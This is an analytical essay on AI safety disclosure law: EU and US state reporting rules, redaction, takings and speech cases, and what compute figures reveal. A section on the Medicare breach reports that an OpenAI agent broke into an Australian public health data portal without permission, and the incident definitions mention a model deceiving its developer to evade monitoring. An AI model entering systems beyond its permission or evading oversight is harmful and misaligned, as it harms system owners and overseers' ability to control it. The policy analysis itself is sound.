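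The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires less. Since 11 September 2026, makers of products with digital components have had to report a flaw only if attackers are already exploiting it, though they must also report severe security incidents. The first warning is due within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix is available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

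Dozens of security experts objected to an earlier draft in an open letter in October 2023. They argued that it would give many government agencies a running list of unrepaired flaws, which would attract hackers and which governments might use for spying. They also argued that researchers might report fewer flaws. The final law kept the 24-hour deadline but allows a national team to delay passing a report on. In exceptional cases, ENISA at first learns only that a report exists, which product it concerns, the general nature of the attack, and that the maker has cited security grounds for withholding the rest.

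This exception is a useful model for AI incident reports, which some laws also require within days or hours. On the first day, an overseer needs to know which model is involved, how serious the problem is and whether the developer has contained it. It rarely needs the method that early.

### Break-ins at regulators

Hackers do find regulators' files attractive, as the experts said. In February 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, discovered that intruders had been reading its email. Bloomberg reported that they had got into about 100 officials' accounts and more than 150,000 messages since mid-2023. Some messages contained highly sensitive information about banks' finances. The break-in also harmed supervision, because JPMorgan Chase and BNY responded by limiting the information they sent the regulator electronically.

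In January 2024 intruders broke into a US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) system that held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their own weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that the intruders had copied anything but could not rule out that they had seen the files, and it notified the plants in June. The law authorising CISA's chemical security programme had expired in July 2023, so the agency was still storing plans it could no longer demand. Companies reacted more mildly here, and the industry's main trade group kept asking Congress to renew the programme.

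Hackers got into the SEC's filing system in 2016 and read companies' earnings announcements before publication. According to the SEC's complaint, traders working with them used 157 of these announcements to make at least $4.1 million.

Three break-ins don't show how often regulators lose data, and hackers also break into the companies themselves. But a regulator's copy gives attackers a second target, and one regulator may hold the secrets of a whole industry. As the threshold model predicts, developers that expect leaks might give the overseer only the legal minimum.

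The overseer could limit what attackers gain from its files by storing less. It could examine the most dangerous material on the developer's premises and keep only its conclusions, as long as the developer has to preserve the originals in case of a dispute. It could also delete attack methods once the developer has fixed the weakness. The chemical-plant case supports setting a deletion date in law, since an agency otherwise has little reason to clear out old files.

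### Reading without copying

American law on chemical accidents provides a compromise between publication and secrecy. Under a 1990 law, about 15,000 plants had to submit risk plans by June 1999. Each plan included a worst-case scenario showing how far a toxic cloud or explosion could reach and how many people lived within that range. The Environmental Protection Agency considered posting these scenarios online. The FBI and others warned that terrorists could search them for the deadliest targets, and Congress blocked the posting in August 1999.

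A year later the government decided to provide at least 50 supervised reading rooms. Visitors show identification and may read the scenarios for up to ten plants a month, plus those for plants that could affect the area where they live or work. They may take notes but not copies. People can also ask whether an accident could reach a particular address, and get a yes or no.

These limits suit neighbours, who care about one or two plants, much better than someone who wants to rank every plant in the country. Fifty people each reading ten scenarios a month would need 30 months to read all 15,000. The rooms do little to stop an attacker who has already chosen a plant. They also make it hard for journalists to compare plants, which is a real loss because local newspapers seem to have contributed a lot to cleaner fracking. Nobody has measured how much security the restrictions added.

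Reading rooms could work for AI material that is dangerous mainly in bulk. A competitor that wants to train its own model on thousands of transcripts gains little from reading a few under supervision. Reading rooms are unsuitable for a short attack method, which a visitor could remember.

### A weakness that no single company can repair

Coordinated disclosure assumes that somebody can write a patch, but fixing the weaknesses described in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026) will take far more than that. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

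On 5 December 2026 they told the public that the weaknesses exist, lie in the underlying mathematics and are not an immediate threat. They said the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact timelines of the discoveries. They did not say why they withheld the timelines, but these could hint at how much computing an imitator would need.

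The remedy is for everyone to adopt the newer standards, which normally takes years. Keeping the weaknesses secret until then would have removed the main reason to hurry. Both companies now plan to switch in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. Hostile governments also learn from the announcement that such weaknesses are worth looking for, but the companies argue that slowing research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. On balance, publishing the bare finding early seems right.

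Vagueness also did harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their statements. The government had made its announcement on 2 December, three days before the companies made theirs. A joint account of how serious the problem was and which standards were still safe would probably have prevented some of the alarm, and would have given attackers very little extra. The public still can't check the finding, so it has to rely on the government's assessment of secret evidence.

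### What an attacker can use

The evidence supports dividing AI security information by how much work it saves an attacker:

| Detail | AI example | Security cost before repair | Security cost after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Instructions that defeat a safeguard | High | Low for a model on the developer's servers; high for downloaded copies |
| Location of a specific weakness | The kind of request that a filter misses | High | Low, if the repair works |
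| Model and severity | A named model has a serious safeguard failure | Some, because it narrows the search | Very low |
| Existence | Testers found at least one way past the safeguards | Usually low | Very low |
| Status | The developer has received the report and is working on a repair | Usually low | Very low |

The evidence is strongest for methods, because Cyentia could count attacks on flaws with and without exploit code. The low ratings for existence and status rest more on judgement. They also depend on the assumption that a hint leaves an attacker with a lot of work, and AI is reducing that work, as Calif's attacks on PHP showed. Before publishing even a vague warning about an unrepaired weakness, an overseer could give the warning to a testing team with a strong AI model and see how quickly they find the weakness. If they find it in an afternoon, the overseer should hold the warning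 until the weakness is repaired, unless people need it to protect themselves in the meantime.

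## The legal record on what must be disclosed and what courts allow

The evidence so far mostly supports publishing findings and giving methods to an overseer in confidence. Current law requires only part of this. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all require frontier developers to publish some safety information and to report some more privately. In the EU, officials can normally read the full documents behind the public versions, while officials in the three states mostly get the same redacted text as the public.

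### Four laws compared

The California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts for advice, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) then rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to follow much of California's wording. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). In July, Illinois enacted the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

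The state laws put their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk." A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply with the Act.

| Item | California | New York | Illinois | EU (Act and Code) |
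|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Registration from January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Public; approach to ten topics; yearly review; changes published within 30 days | Public; same topics "in detail"; same deadlines | As California, plus a yearly outside audit | Full text to the AI Office within 5 business days of completion; public summary where needed |
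| Model report | Public; summaries of risk assessments, results and outsiders' role; by release | Same | Same, in machine-readable form | Full text to the AI Office by release; public summary where needed |
| Compute and architecture | Not required | Not required | Not required | AI Office, on request |
| Risk from internal use | Summary to the Office of Emergency Services every 3 months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Summary to a new office in the Department of Financial Services; same interval, or another that the office accepts | Summary to the emergency management agency; same interval, or another that the agency accepts | No separate regular report |
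| Serious incidents | Short statement to the Office of Emergency Services in 15 days | Short statement to the new office in 72 hours | Short statement to the agency and attorney general in 72 hours | AI Office in 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent danger to life | Suitable authority in 24 hours | Same | Same | No separate deadline |
| Unredacted originals | Developer keeps them for 5 years | Same | Same, but the auditor may read them | AI Office normally receives them |
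| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Lawmakers agree most on requiring a framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this requirement and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A framework law deals with this by letting the developer write its own rules and fining it for breaking them.

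This keeps the rules current, but it makes precise promises riskier for developers than vague ones. The attorney general can prove that a developer broke a promise to delay releasing any model that scores above a stated level, but would struggle to prove that it failed to take "appropriate" precautions. New York's demand for detail may help a bit, and so might public criticism of vague frameworks, an approach that worked for the SEC.

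Model reports have a similar weakness, because no state requires any particular test and a developer summarises only the assessments it made under its own framework. A framework with few tests therefore produces a short report. However, all three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, which gives readers some reason to believe the reported results.

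Frontier developers with lower revenue must publish only basic facts, such as a model's release date and intended uses. They must also report serious incidents, but the fines in all three states apply only to large developers, so a new company with a powerful model and few customers would face no fine under these laws for failing to report one. This is a serious gap, because a company can raise billions of dollars for training long before it earns $500 million a year.

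None of the state laws requires developers to disclose a training compute figure. New York and Illinois will still reveal a very coarse one, because both will publish lists of registered large developers, and a company must register before developing a model in the state that is meant to exceed 10^26 operations. The lists will reveal nothing new about established developers, but rivals could learn from them that a newcomer has a very large training run planned or under way.

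### What stays out of the public record

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have made developers publish their risk assessments for internal models. The Legislature's analysis lists the switch to confidential summaries among the late changes, along with a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Confidentiality is defensible because rivals could learn from details of internal use. Requiring only summaries is harder to defend, because the law gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to request the full assessments. Without them, its staff can't easily tell a careful assessment from a careless one.

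All three states exempt these summaries and the incident reports from public-records requests. Illinois also exempts auditors' working papers. New York's exemption covers internal-use reports made under section 1421 of the law, but section 1422 is the one that requires them, apparently because of a drafting error. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature meant it, but a developer might reasonably want the text corrected before sending anything sensitive.

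Officials can still share exempt reports with each other. California and Illinois allow sharing with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but officials must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. New York allows sharing with any other government body and makes weighing those risks optional. Each extra recipient holds another set of files that hackers could target.

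California and Illinois limit access to internal-use reports to staff who need to know, but no state sets a date for deleting them. The EU AI Act's rule is better because officials may request only data they strictly need, must protect it, and must delete it once they no longer need it. American states could copy that rule with little downside, provided developers keep the originals.

The public will learn about incidents mainly from yearly summaries that name no company. These start in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because there are so few developers, a useful summary may identify the company anyway, which will tempt officials to be vague.

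### Redactions that no official has to check

The three states use nearly identical redaction clauses. A developer may redact whatever is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the redacted information, and it must keep the unredacted version for five years.

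Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, criticised the drafts of these clauses because nobody had to test the developer's claims. The legal definition of a trade secret is broad enough to cover a test procedure, or even the fact that a company is pursuing some capability. Courts usually settle doubtful claims only when someone sues, and until then a developer can redact anything it has an argument for redacting. This worry is realistic, since companies redacted more contracts once they no longer needed the SEC's approval to do so.

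Hattingh noted that every state's draft except California's would let the attorney general request the unredacted document, but New York's final law contains no such right. An attorney general who sued a developer could presumably demand the original as evidence, and the five-year rule would ensure that it still existed, but someone would first have to suspect a violation. New York also dropped a duty to hire an auditor, after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

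That person could be an employee. California and Illinois protect staff who manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, and an unnecessary redaction is arguably a violation. New York's final text has no such protection. California removed contractors from its version, so it doesn't cover many of the people who test models.

Illinois has the best check. From 2028, an independent auditor will read the unredacted documents and judge whether the developer complied with the law, including the redaction clause. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and forbid notes or copies. But the developer redacts the auditor's report before sending it to the state, and even officials who ask to see the report get a redacted copy. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, the developer may be able to hide the details from the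 agency that is supposed to act on them.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The law bars either from having a financial interest in the other and prohibits payment that depends on the result, but an auditor may still want to be rehired the next year. Hattingh doubts that private auditors would have the interest or expertise to settle disputed trade-secret claims. The simplest improvement would be to send the auditor's full report to the state in confidence. Illinois already exempts unredacted audit reports from public-records requests, though the law doesn't require developers to submit them.

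Hattingh proposes two remedies. The first is a public-interest exception that would prevent a developer from using trade secrecy to withhold information the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risk. The developer could still redact that information for security reasons. The second is a dispute procedure in which the developer would send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the developer and considering other ways to inform the public.

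Musser (2026) makes a good case for the other side in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explaining that trade secrecy is often the only legal protection an AI company has. A training process produces the model's weights, so they lack the human authorship that copyright requires. Patents don't cover abstract ideas, and much progress comes from better data, more computing power and accumulated know-how, which are hard to define in a patent application. A developer that must publish a method is therefore in much the same position as Pennsylvania's drillers and gets no compensation for what rivals learn.

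Musser adds that AI is unusually easy to reverse-engineer, but this part of the argument is weaker. Distillation uses a model's outputs, which customers can already see, so redacting a safety report does little to prevent it. Disclosing how a company collects its data is a better example of the risk, because an attacker could use the description to plant harmful material where the company will find it.

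The dispute procedure is the safer of Hattingh's two remedies to adopt first. The public-interest exception would sometimes force a developer to publish a valuable method when an overseer could have examined it privately and published a verdict. Hattingh considers the exception more important, largely because it would stop developers from assuming that the law will always protect their secrets. But a legislature can state plainly that this protection has limits without ordering any particular secret to be published.

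Reviewing every redaction might be too much work for a small office, but it could review a sample, as the Environmental Protection Agency does under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a federal law on chemicals. The agency must review at least a quarter of most types of confidentiality claims. The claims generally expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again. An AI law would need a much shorter period, perhaps two years.

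### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The state laws would probably not have required OpenAI to report this to anyone, even if all three had been in force. They define a "critical safety incident" as one of four events:

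- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. Catastrophic means, roughly, more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- Outside a test, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

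A break-in with minor effects meets none of the first three criteria. It could meet the last only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI and shown a greater risk of catastrophe. The definition also excludes the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody is hurt. That exclusion is hard to defend, because a thief could remove the safeguards and use the model for years, and the best time to warn an overseer is before that happens. California's whistleblower chapter uses a wider definition that includes thefts causing property damage.

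The deadline would not have helped either, because deadlines apply only to events that the definition covers. That limits even New York's 72-hour deadline, which is much better than California's 15 days for containing an attack. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, lists the shorter deadline among the law's marked departures from California's. Even if OpenAI had reported the break-in to California, the state's list of agencies that may receive such a report would not have let it share the report with a foreign government.

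European law might have covered a similar breach in Europe. It defines serious incidents to include serious harm to health, property or critical infrastructure, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, which could apply to a breach of health records. It is less clear that a minor intrusion would qualify. The Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model, ten for deaths and 15 for other serious harm.

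A better rule would cover any case in which a developer's model enters someone else's computer system without permission, whether or not it causes injury. The developer would have to tell the system's owner and the overseer within 72 hours. Data-breach laws usually require the organisation that held the data to report, but that organisation may not know about the intrusion, while the developer has the agent's logs. The notice wouldn't need to describe the agent's method, so it would help attackers very little. Developers might have to send many minor notices, but a short form would limit the work, and the overseer should want to know about a pattern of small break-ins.

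### Proposals in Congress

No federal law requires similar reports. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals before Congress as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | Distinctive terms |
|---|---|---|
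| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Approval needed before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | One Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies; developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties; most measures take 18 months to start |

The SAFE AI draft is the most interesting for disclosure because an evaluator inside the company can read transcripts and inspect safeguards without the government needing to store a copy. The liability rule would also give developers a reason to worry about incidents like the one in Australia, though liability can discourage prompt reporting unless the law also penalises failure to report.

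Anthropic has circulated a weaker bill. It would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

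Much of the dispute is over whether federal law should replace state law. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a commentary on Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, argues that it must, because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. The patchwork has so far added fairly little to the cost of reporting, since the three states copied most of each other's definitions. Each state also lets a developer satisfy its incident rules by following a federal standard that the state has approved as at least substantially equivalent. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would approve only a federal standard that also required audits.

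A weak federal law that overrode the states could therefore leave overseers with less information than they have now. Federal officials already test some models, but they have not published the terms of that arrangement.

### When publication takes property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution prevents the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court decided that this "Takings Clause" can protect trade secrets.

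Monsanto gave the Environmental Protection Agency safety data to register its pesticides. From 1972 to 1978, federal law let companies mark such data as trade secrets and promised not to reveal them. Congress then changed the law so that the agency could publish safety data and use one company's data to assess a competitor's product. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that using or publishing the trade secrets submitted from 1972 to 1978 in this way could be a taking of Monsanto's property, because the company had relied on the promise. Data submitted after the change had no such protection, because Monsanto knew the new terms when it applied. Data submitted before 1972 had none either, because the law had not yet promised confidentiality.

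The court left the publication rule in place because Monsanto could go through arbitration and then claim compensation from the government.

Tobacco companies won more in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), when a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts disclosure law. The law required them to report the ingredients of each brand and let the state publish the lists if that might reduce risks to public health. The state had never promised secrecy, but the court found that the companies could reasonably expect it because American law had traditionally let them keep their recipes secret. The Massachusetts law also offered no compensation.

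According to Musser, the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought that publication is automatically a taking because it completely destroys a trade secret. The other applied the balancing test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978), which considers how much value the owner loses, whether the owner had a reasonable "investment-backed" expectation, and the character of the government's action. This split makes the case a poor guide to how another court would rule. Musser knows of no other case in which a court struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets.

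Both cases depended on what the government did with the information after receiving it. Keeping a report confidential preserves the secret, so takings law is a much smaller obstacle to informing an overseer than to informing the public. The states could have required unredacted originals and kept them confidential with little risk under the Takings Clause.

### xAI and the training-data law

The first major legal test of AI disclosure rules concerns a different California law, AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026. Developers of generative AI must publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, including its sources or owners, its scale, how they collected and processed it, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Unlike SB 53, the law has no exception for trade secrets, and it covers models released since 2022.

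Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025, claiming that the summary would destroy the company's trade secrets about how it selects and uses data. Musser reports that a federal judge refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026 because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any trade secret. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

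*xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) examines both forms of the takings claim. The bolder one is that the law takes xAI's property automatically. Hattingh knows of no company that has won with this claim, though one judge in *Philip Morris* accepted it. The claim also requires xAI to show that the summary itself reveals a secret. If xAI has a clever way of filtering data, it can disclose that it filters data without explaining how. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published summaries.

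The claim under the balancing test is more plausible but still looks weak. California already required disclosures about products from cleaning chemicals to cookware, and AI was too new to have a tradition of secrecy, so xAI had some reason to expect such a rule, though it says it had none. xAI's strongest point is that the law reaches back to 2022, because a company can't now withdraw from a market it was in four years ago. Hattingh also concedes that a report to regulators might serve part of the public interest. But the summary does have safety uses, such as judging whether test questions leaked into the training data.

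If the appeals court agrees with the trial judge, states will have a fairly strong legal basis for requiring general descriptions, but the ruling wouldn't settle how much detail a law can require. A requirement to publish the proportions of a data mixture or the details of a filter would be much easier to challenge in court and much more useful to competitors. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are safer from legal challenge than AB 2013 because they let developers redact trade secrets and address a more serious danger.

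### Compelled speech

xAI also argues that AB 2013 forces it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let governments require businesses to state factual and uncontroversial information about their services, as long as the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not too burdensome. California defends AB 2013 by citing an important governmental interest in transparency (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* describes its brief). The speech claim did not win xAI an injunction in March either.

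Hattingh thinks that AI laws can meet this objection by requiring only factual commercial disclosures related to safety. That is probably right for test results and incidents, but requirements to describe risks are easier to challenge. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit sided with X, the social media company, against a California law that required platforms to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. That year it also ruled against a requirement that online businesses assess the harm their services might do to children. California had pointed out that the assessments would be confidential, but the court did not accept that this put them outside the First Amendment. Confidential reporting therefore solves most of the takings problem but only part of the speech problem.

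A climate case from November 2026 suggests which mandatory disclosures courts may allow. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. The blocked reports depend more on estimates and judgement than the permitted figures, which are close to measurements of what a company does.

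If courts treat AI the same way, a law is safest when it requires a developer to report what it tested, what score the model got and what the developer then changed. Requiring the developer's opinion of the overall danger is more open to challenge. The factual requirements also produce better reports. The Ninth Circuit's decisions don't bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, which could be stricter or more lenient.

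### Promises that outlast the law

A legislature can repeal a law that promises secrecy, but under *Monsanto* it may have to compensate companies that relied on the promise. Suppose a developer describes its monitoring system to California in 2027, when the law exempts the report from public-records requests. If the state decides in 2030 to publish such reports, the developer can argue that it wrote the 2027 report relying on that exemption. The state would face much less legal risk in applying the new rule to reports written after 2030.

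*Philip Morris* extends the problem to information that developers never submitted. If every AI law lets companies redact all their trade secrets, a court may eventually conclude that the companies had good reason to expect this to continue. Hattingh therefore wants the first laws to limit secrecy, before such an expectation forms. New York has partly done this, perhaps unintentionally. Its law states that the new office may consider further reporting and publication rules, including a duty for developers to send it their frameworks and information after an incident. A developer that invests in New York with this notice has a weaker claim that it did not expect such rules.

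The danger of owing compensation is real but easy to exaggerate for AI, because compensation normally depends on what the property is worth when the government takes it. A training method worth $200 million in 2027 might be worth $5 million in 2030 because rivals have found something better. If the government took it in 2030, it would owe the smaller sum. Old confidentiality promises therefore cost the government most when a secret keeps its value for a long time.

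Musser gives lawmakers four pieces of advice. They should consider rules that need no publication, such as numerical performance standards or liability for harm. They should avoid promising permanent secrecy, especially where a company submits information in return for a licence. They should create a way to claim compensation, such as arbitration, so that a court has less reason to strike down the whole law. And they should be ready to defend disclosure in court as a response to an emergency or a public health threat, since states have traditionally had more freedom to act in such cases.

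The advice on compensation is the most clearly useful, because compensation worked in *Monsanto* and its absence was one reason the court struck down the law in *Philip Morris*. Performance standards are less promising for now, because there is no agreed score at which a model counts as safe, and an overseer would still need confidential data to verify a model's score.

Developers, like the banks in stress tests, will tell the overseer less if they expect publication. Musser doesn't discuss this drawback of refusing to promise secrecy, but does note that some scholars argue the government cannot lawfully make a company give up its property rights in exchange for a licence. A limited promise would avoid most of both problems. The law could guarantee secrecy for training methods for a fixed number of years, and for an attack method until the developer has fixed the weakness, while warning that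 the overseer may publish test results at any time.

The pesticide law behind *Monsanto* divides information in a similar way. Since 1978 it has generally made safety test results available to the public, while protecting manufacturing processes unless disclosing them is necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk of injury. The Supreme Court held that disclosure under these terms was not a taking when companies knew the terms before submitting their data. An AI law with the same division would have to define which parts of training count as the manufacturing process, and developers would argue for a broad definition.

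## Technical measurements of what model and compute figures give away

Calculating what rivals could learn from each figure can settle part of the argument over what counts as a manufacturing process. Rivals can use some figures to calculate others that the developer never published, while other figures add almost nothing to what outsiders can already estimate. A figure is a good candidate for publication if overseers learn a lot from it and rivals learn little they couldn't have worked out anyway.

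### Two figures give a third

Overseers often ask for a model's training compute (C), its number of parameters (N) and the number of tokens in its training (D). Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, mainly its weights. A rule of thumb connects the three:

C = 6ND

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research group that tracks AI models, explains the factor of 6. To process one token, the network does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of about six.

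Suppose a rival learns that a developer used 6 × 10^26 operations to train a model with 10^12 parameters. Then D = 6 × 10^26 / (6 × 10^12) = 10^14. The developer trained on 100 trillion tokens, or 100 per parameter. Developers run many small experiments to find the best balance between a bigger network and more data, and a rival that knows the answer can skip some of them. If the developer publishes only a range for compute, the rival learns much less:

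| What the rival knows about C | What it knows about N | What it can work out about D | Highest value divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^26 | 10^12 | 10^14 | 1 |
| 6 × 10^26, within 30% | 10^12 | 7 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^14 | 1.9 |
| 10^26 to 10^27 | 10^12 | 1.7 × 10^13 to 1.7 × 10^14 | 10 |
| 10^26 to 10^27 | 5 × 10^11 to 2 × 10^12 | 8.3 × 10^12 to 3.3 × 10^14 | 40 |

The 30% row matters because European guidelines require developers' compute estimates to be accurate to within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. An estimate that accurate is suitable for a regulator checking a threshold, but it is too precise to publish if the parameter count is also public.

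Disclosures that are harmless separately can therefore be revealing together. One law might require a range for compute, a customer manual might give the parameter count, and a training-data law like the one xAI is challenging might require the amount of data. If the parameter count and the amount of data are exact, anyone can use them to calculate the compute, so the range no longer conceals it.

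Rivals can also combine a compute figure with facts about hardware. Suppose they know that the same developer trained on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% of that speed. They could calculate that the run took about 174 days, then estimate when it began and when the chips became free for the next one. A developer that reports only a relative figure, such as "three times the compute of our last model", still reveals the new total if rivals know the old one.

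Before publishing a figure, an overseer should check it against everything already public about the same model. The developer is best placed to list that information, since it knows what it has told customers and other governments.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that the network uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few parts of the network. For these models, N should include only the active parameters. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses 55 billion at a time, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). If a model with these parameter counts had taken 6 × 10^26 operations to train, a rival using the total count would calculate that it was trained on 91 trillion tokens, which is one-twentieth of the correct figure.

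The total parameter count is therefore fairly safe to publish for such a model, as long as the active count stays confidential. For an open-weight model, the total is already public because anyone who downloads the model can count its parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has 3 trillion, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). An overseer can learn little from the total beyond roughly how much hardware someone would need to run a stolen copy.

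The European Union's documentation form already allows for different levels of detail. Dastra's copy has one field for the total number of parameters, to at least two significant figures, and another for the range it falls in. Another copy, IBF Solutions' *Model Documentation Form GPAI*, has tick boxes showing which recipients get each item. With a form like this, a developer can give the more precise number to an overseer and only the range to everyone else.

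D counts tokens again each time the model trains on them. A developer might reach 100 trillion tokens by going through 25 trillion four times, and a rival can't tell from the formula whether tokens were repeated.

Post-training causes a bigger error. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used to take about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Then, around September 2024, researchers found better ways to train models to reason, which let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In this kind of post-training, a model writes many trial answers, and the compute used to write them doesn't follow the formula. If half of the 6 × 10^26 operations went into post-training, the developer pre-trained on 50 trillion tokens instead of 100 trillion.

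This is good news for disclosure. The more kinds of computing a published total includes, the less a rival can infer from it.

### What outsiders can already estimate

When a developer publishes no compute figure, Epoch AI estimates one in up to three ways. If the parameters and data are known, it counts the operations. If the hardware is known, it multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the fraction of top speed they achieve, typically 30–50%. For example, OpenAI trained an early image model, ImageGPT, for about 2,500 chip-days on chips capable of 125 trillion operations per second. At 30% of top speed, the total is 8.1 × 10^21 operations. When both kinds of information are scarce, Epoch AI compares the model's test scores with those of models whose compute it knows.

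Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three grades. It is 90% sure that the true value is within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "likely" one, or a factor of 31 of a "speculative" one. Its figure for GPT-4 is speculative because Epoch relied on second-hand reports.

Suppose Epoch AI estimates that a secretive developer's model took 6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, within a factor of 10. The true figure could then be between 6 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^27. Publishing that it falls between 10^26 and 10^27 would narrow a hundredfold range to a tenfold one. A rival would learn something, but probably less than a tenfold narrowing would suggest, because rivals hire each other's staff and are likely to have better estimates than Epoch AI. If the estimate was already confident, a tenfold range would add almost nothing.

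An overseer can use compute figures to determine whether a threshold applies and how fast a developer is scaling up, but compute is only a rough guide to danger. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks. Epoch AI also roughly estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A regulator that looked only at final training runs might have thought OpenAI was slowing down.

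The same amount of training compute also produces more capable models over time. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, notes that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 outperform older ones trained with the same compute. A fixed legal compute threshold will therefore miss increasingly capable models, so the overseer needs capability results as well as compute figures.

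### Making a large training run look small

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) point out in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that this figure excluded the cost of a stronger model, R1, whose outputs helped to train V3. A developer can also leave out the computing it used to prepare data, train versions it later abandoned, or train several models and pick the best one. Guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would let companies exclude the computing used for discarded versions.

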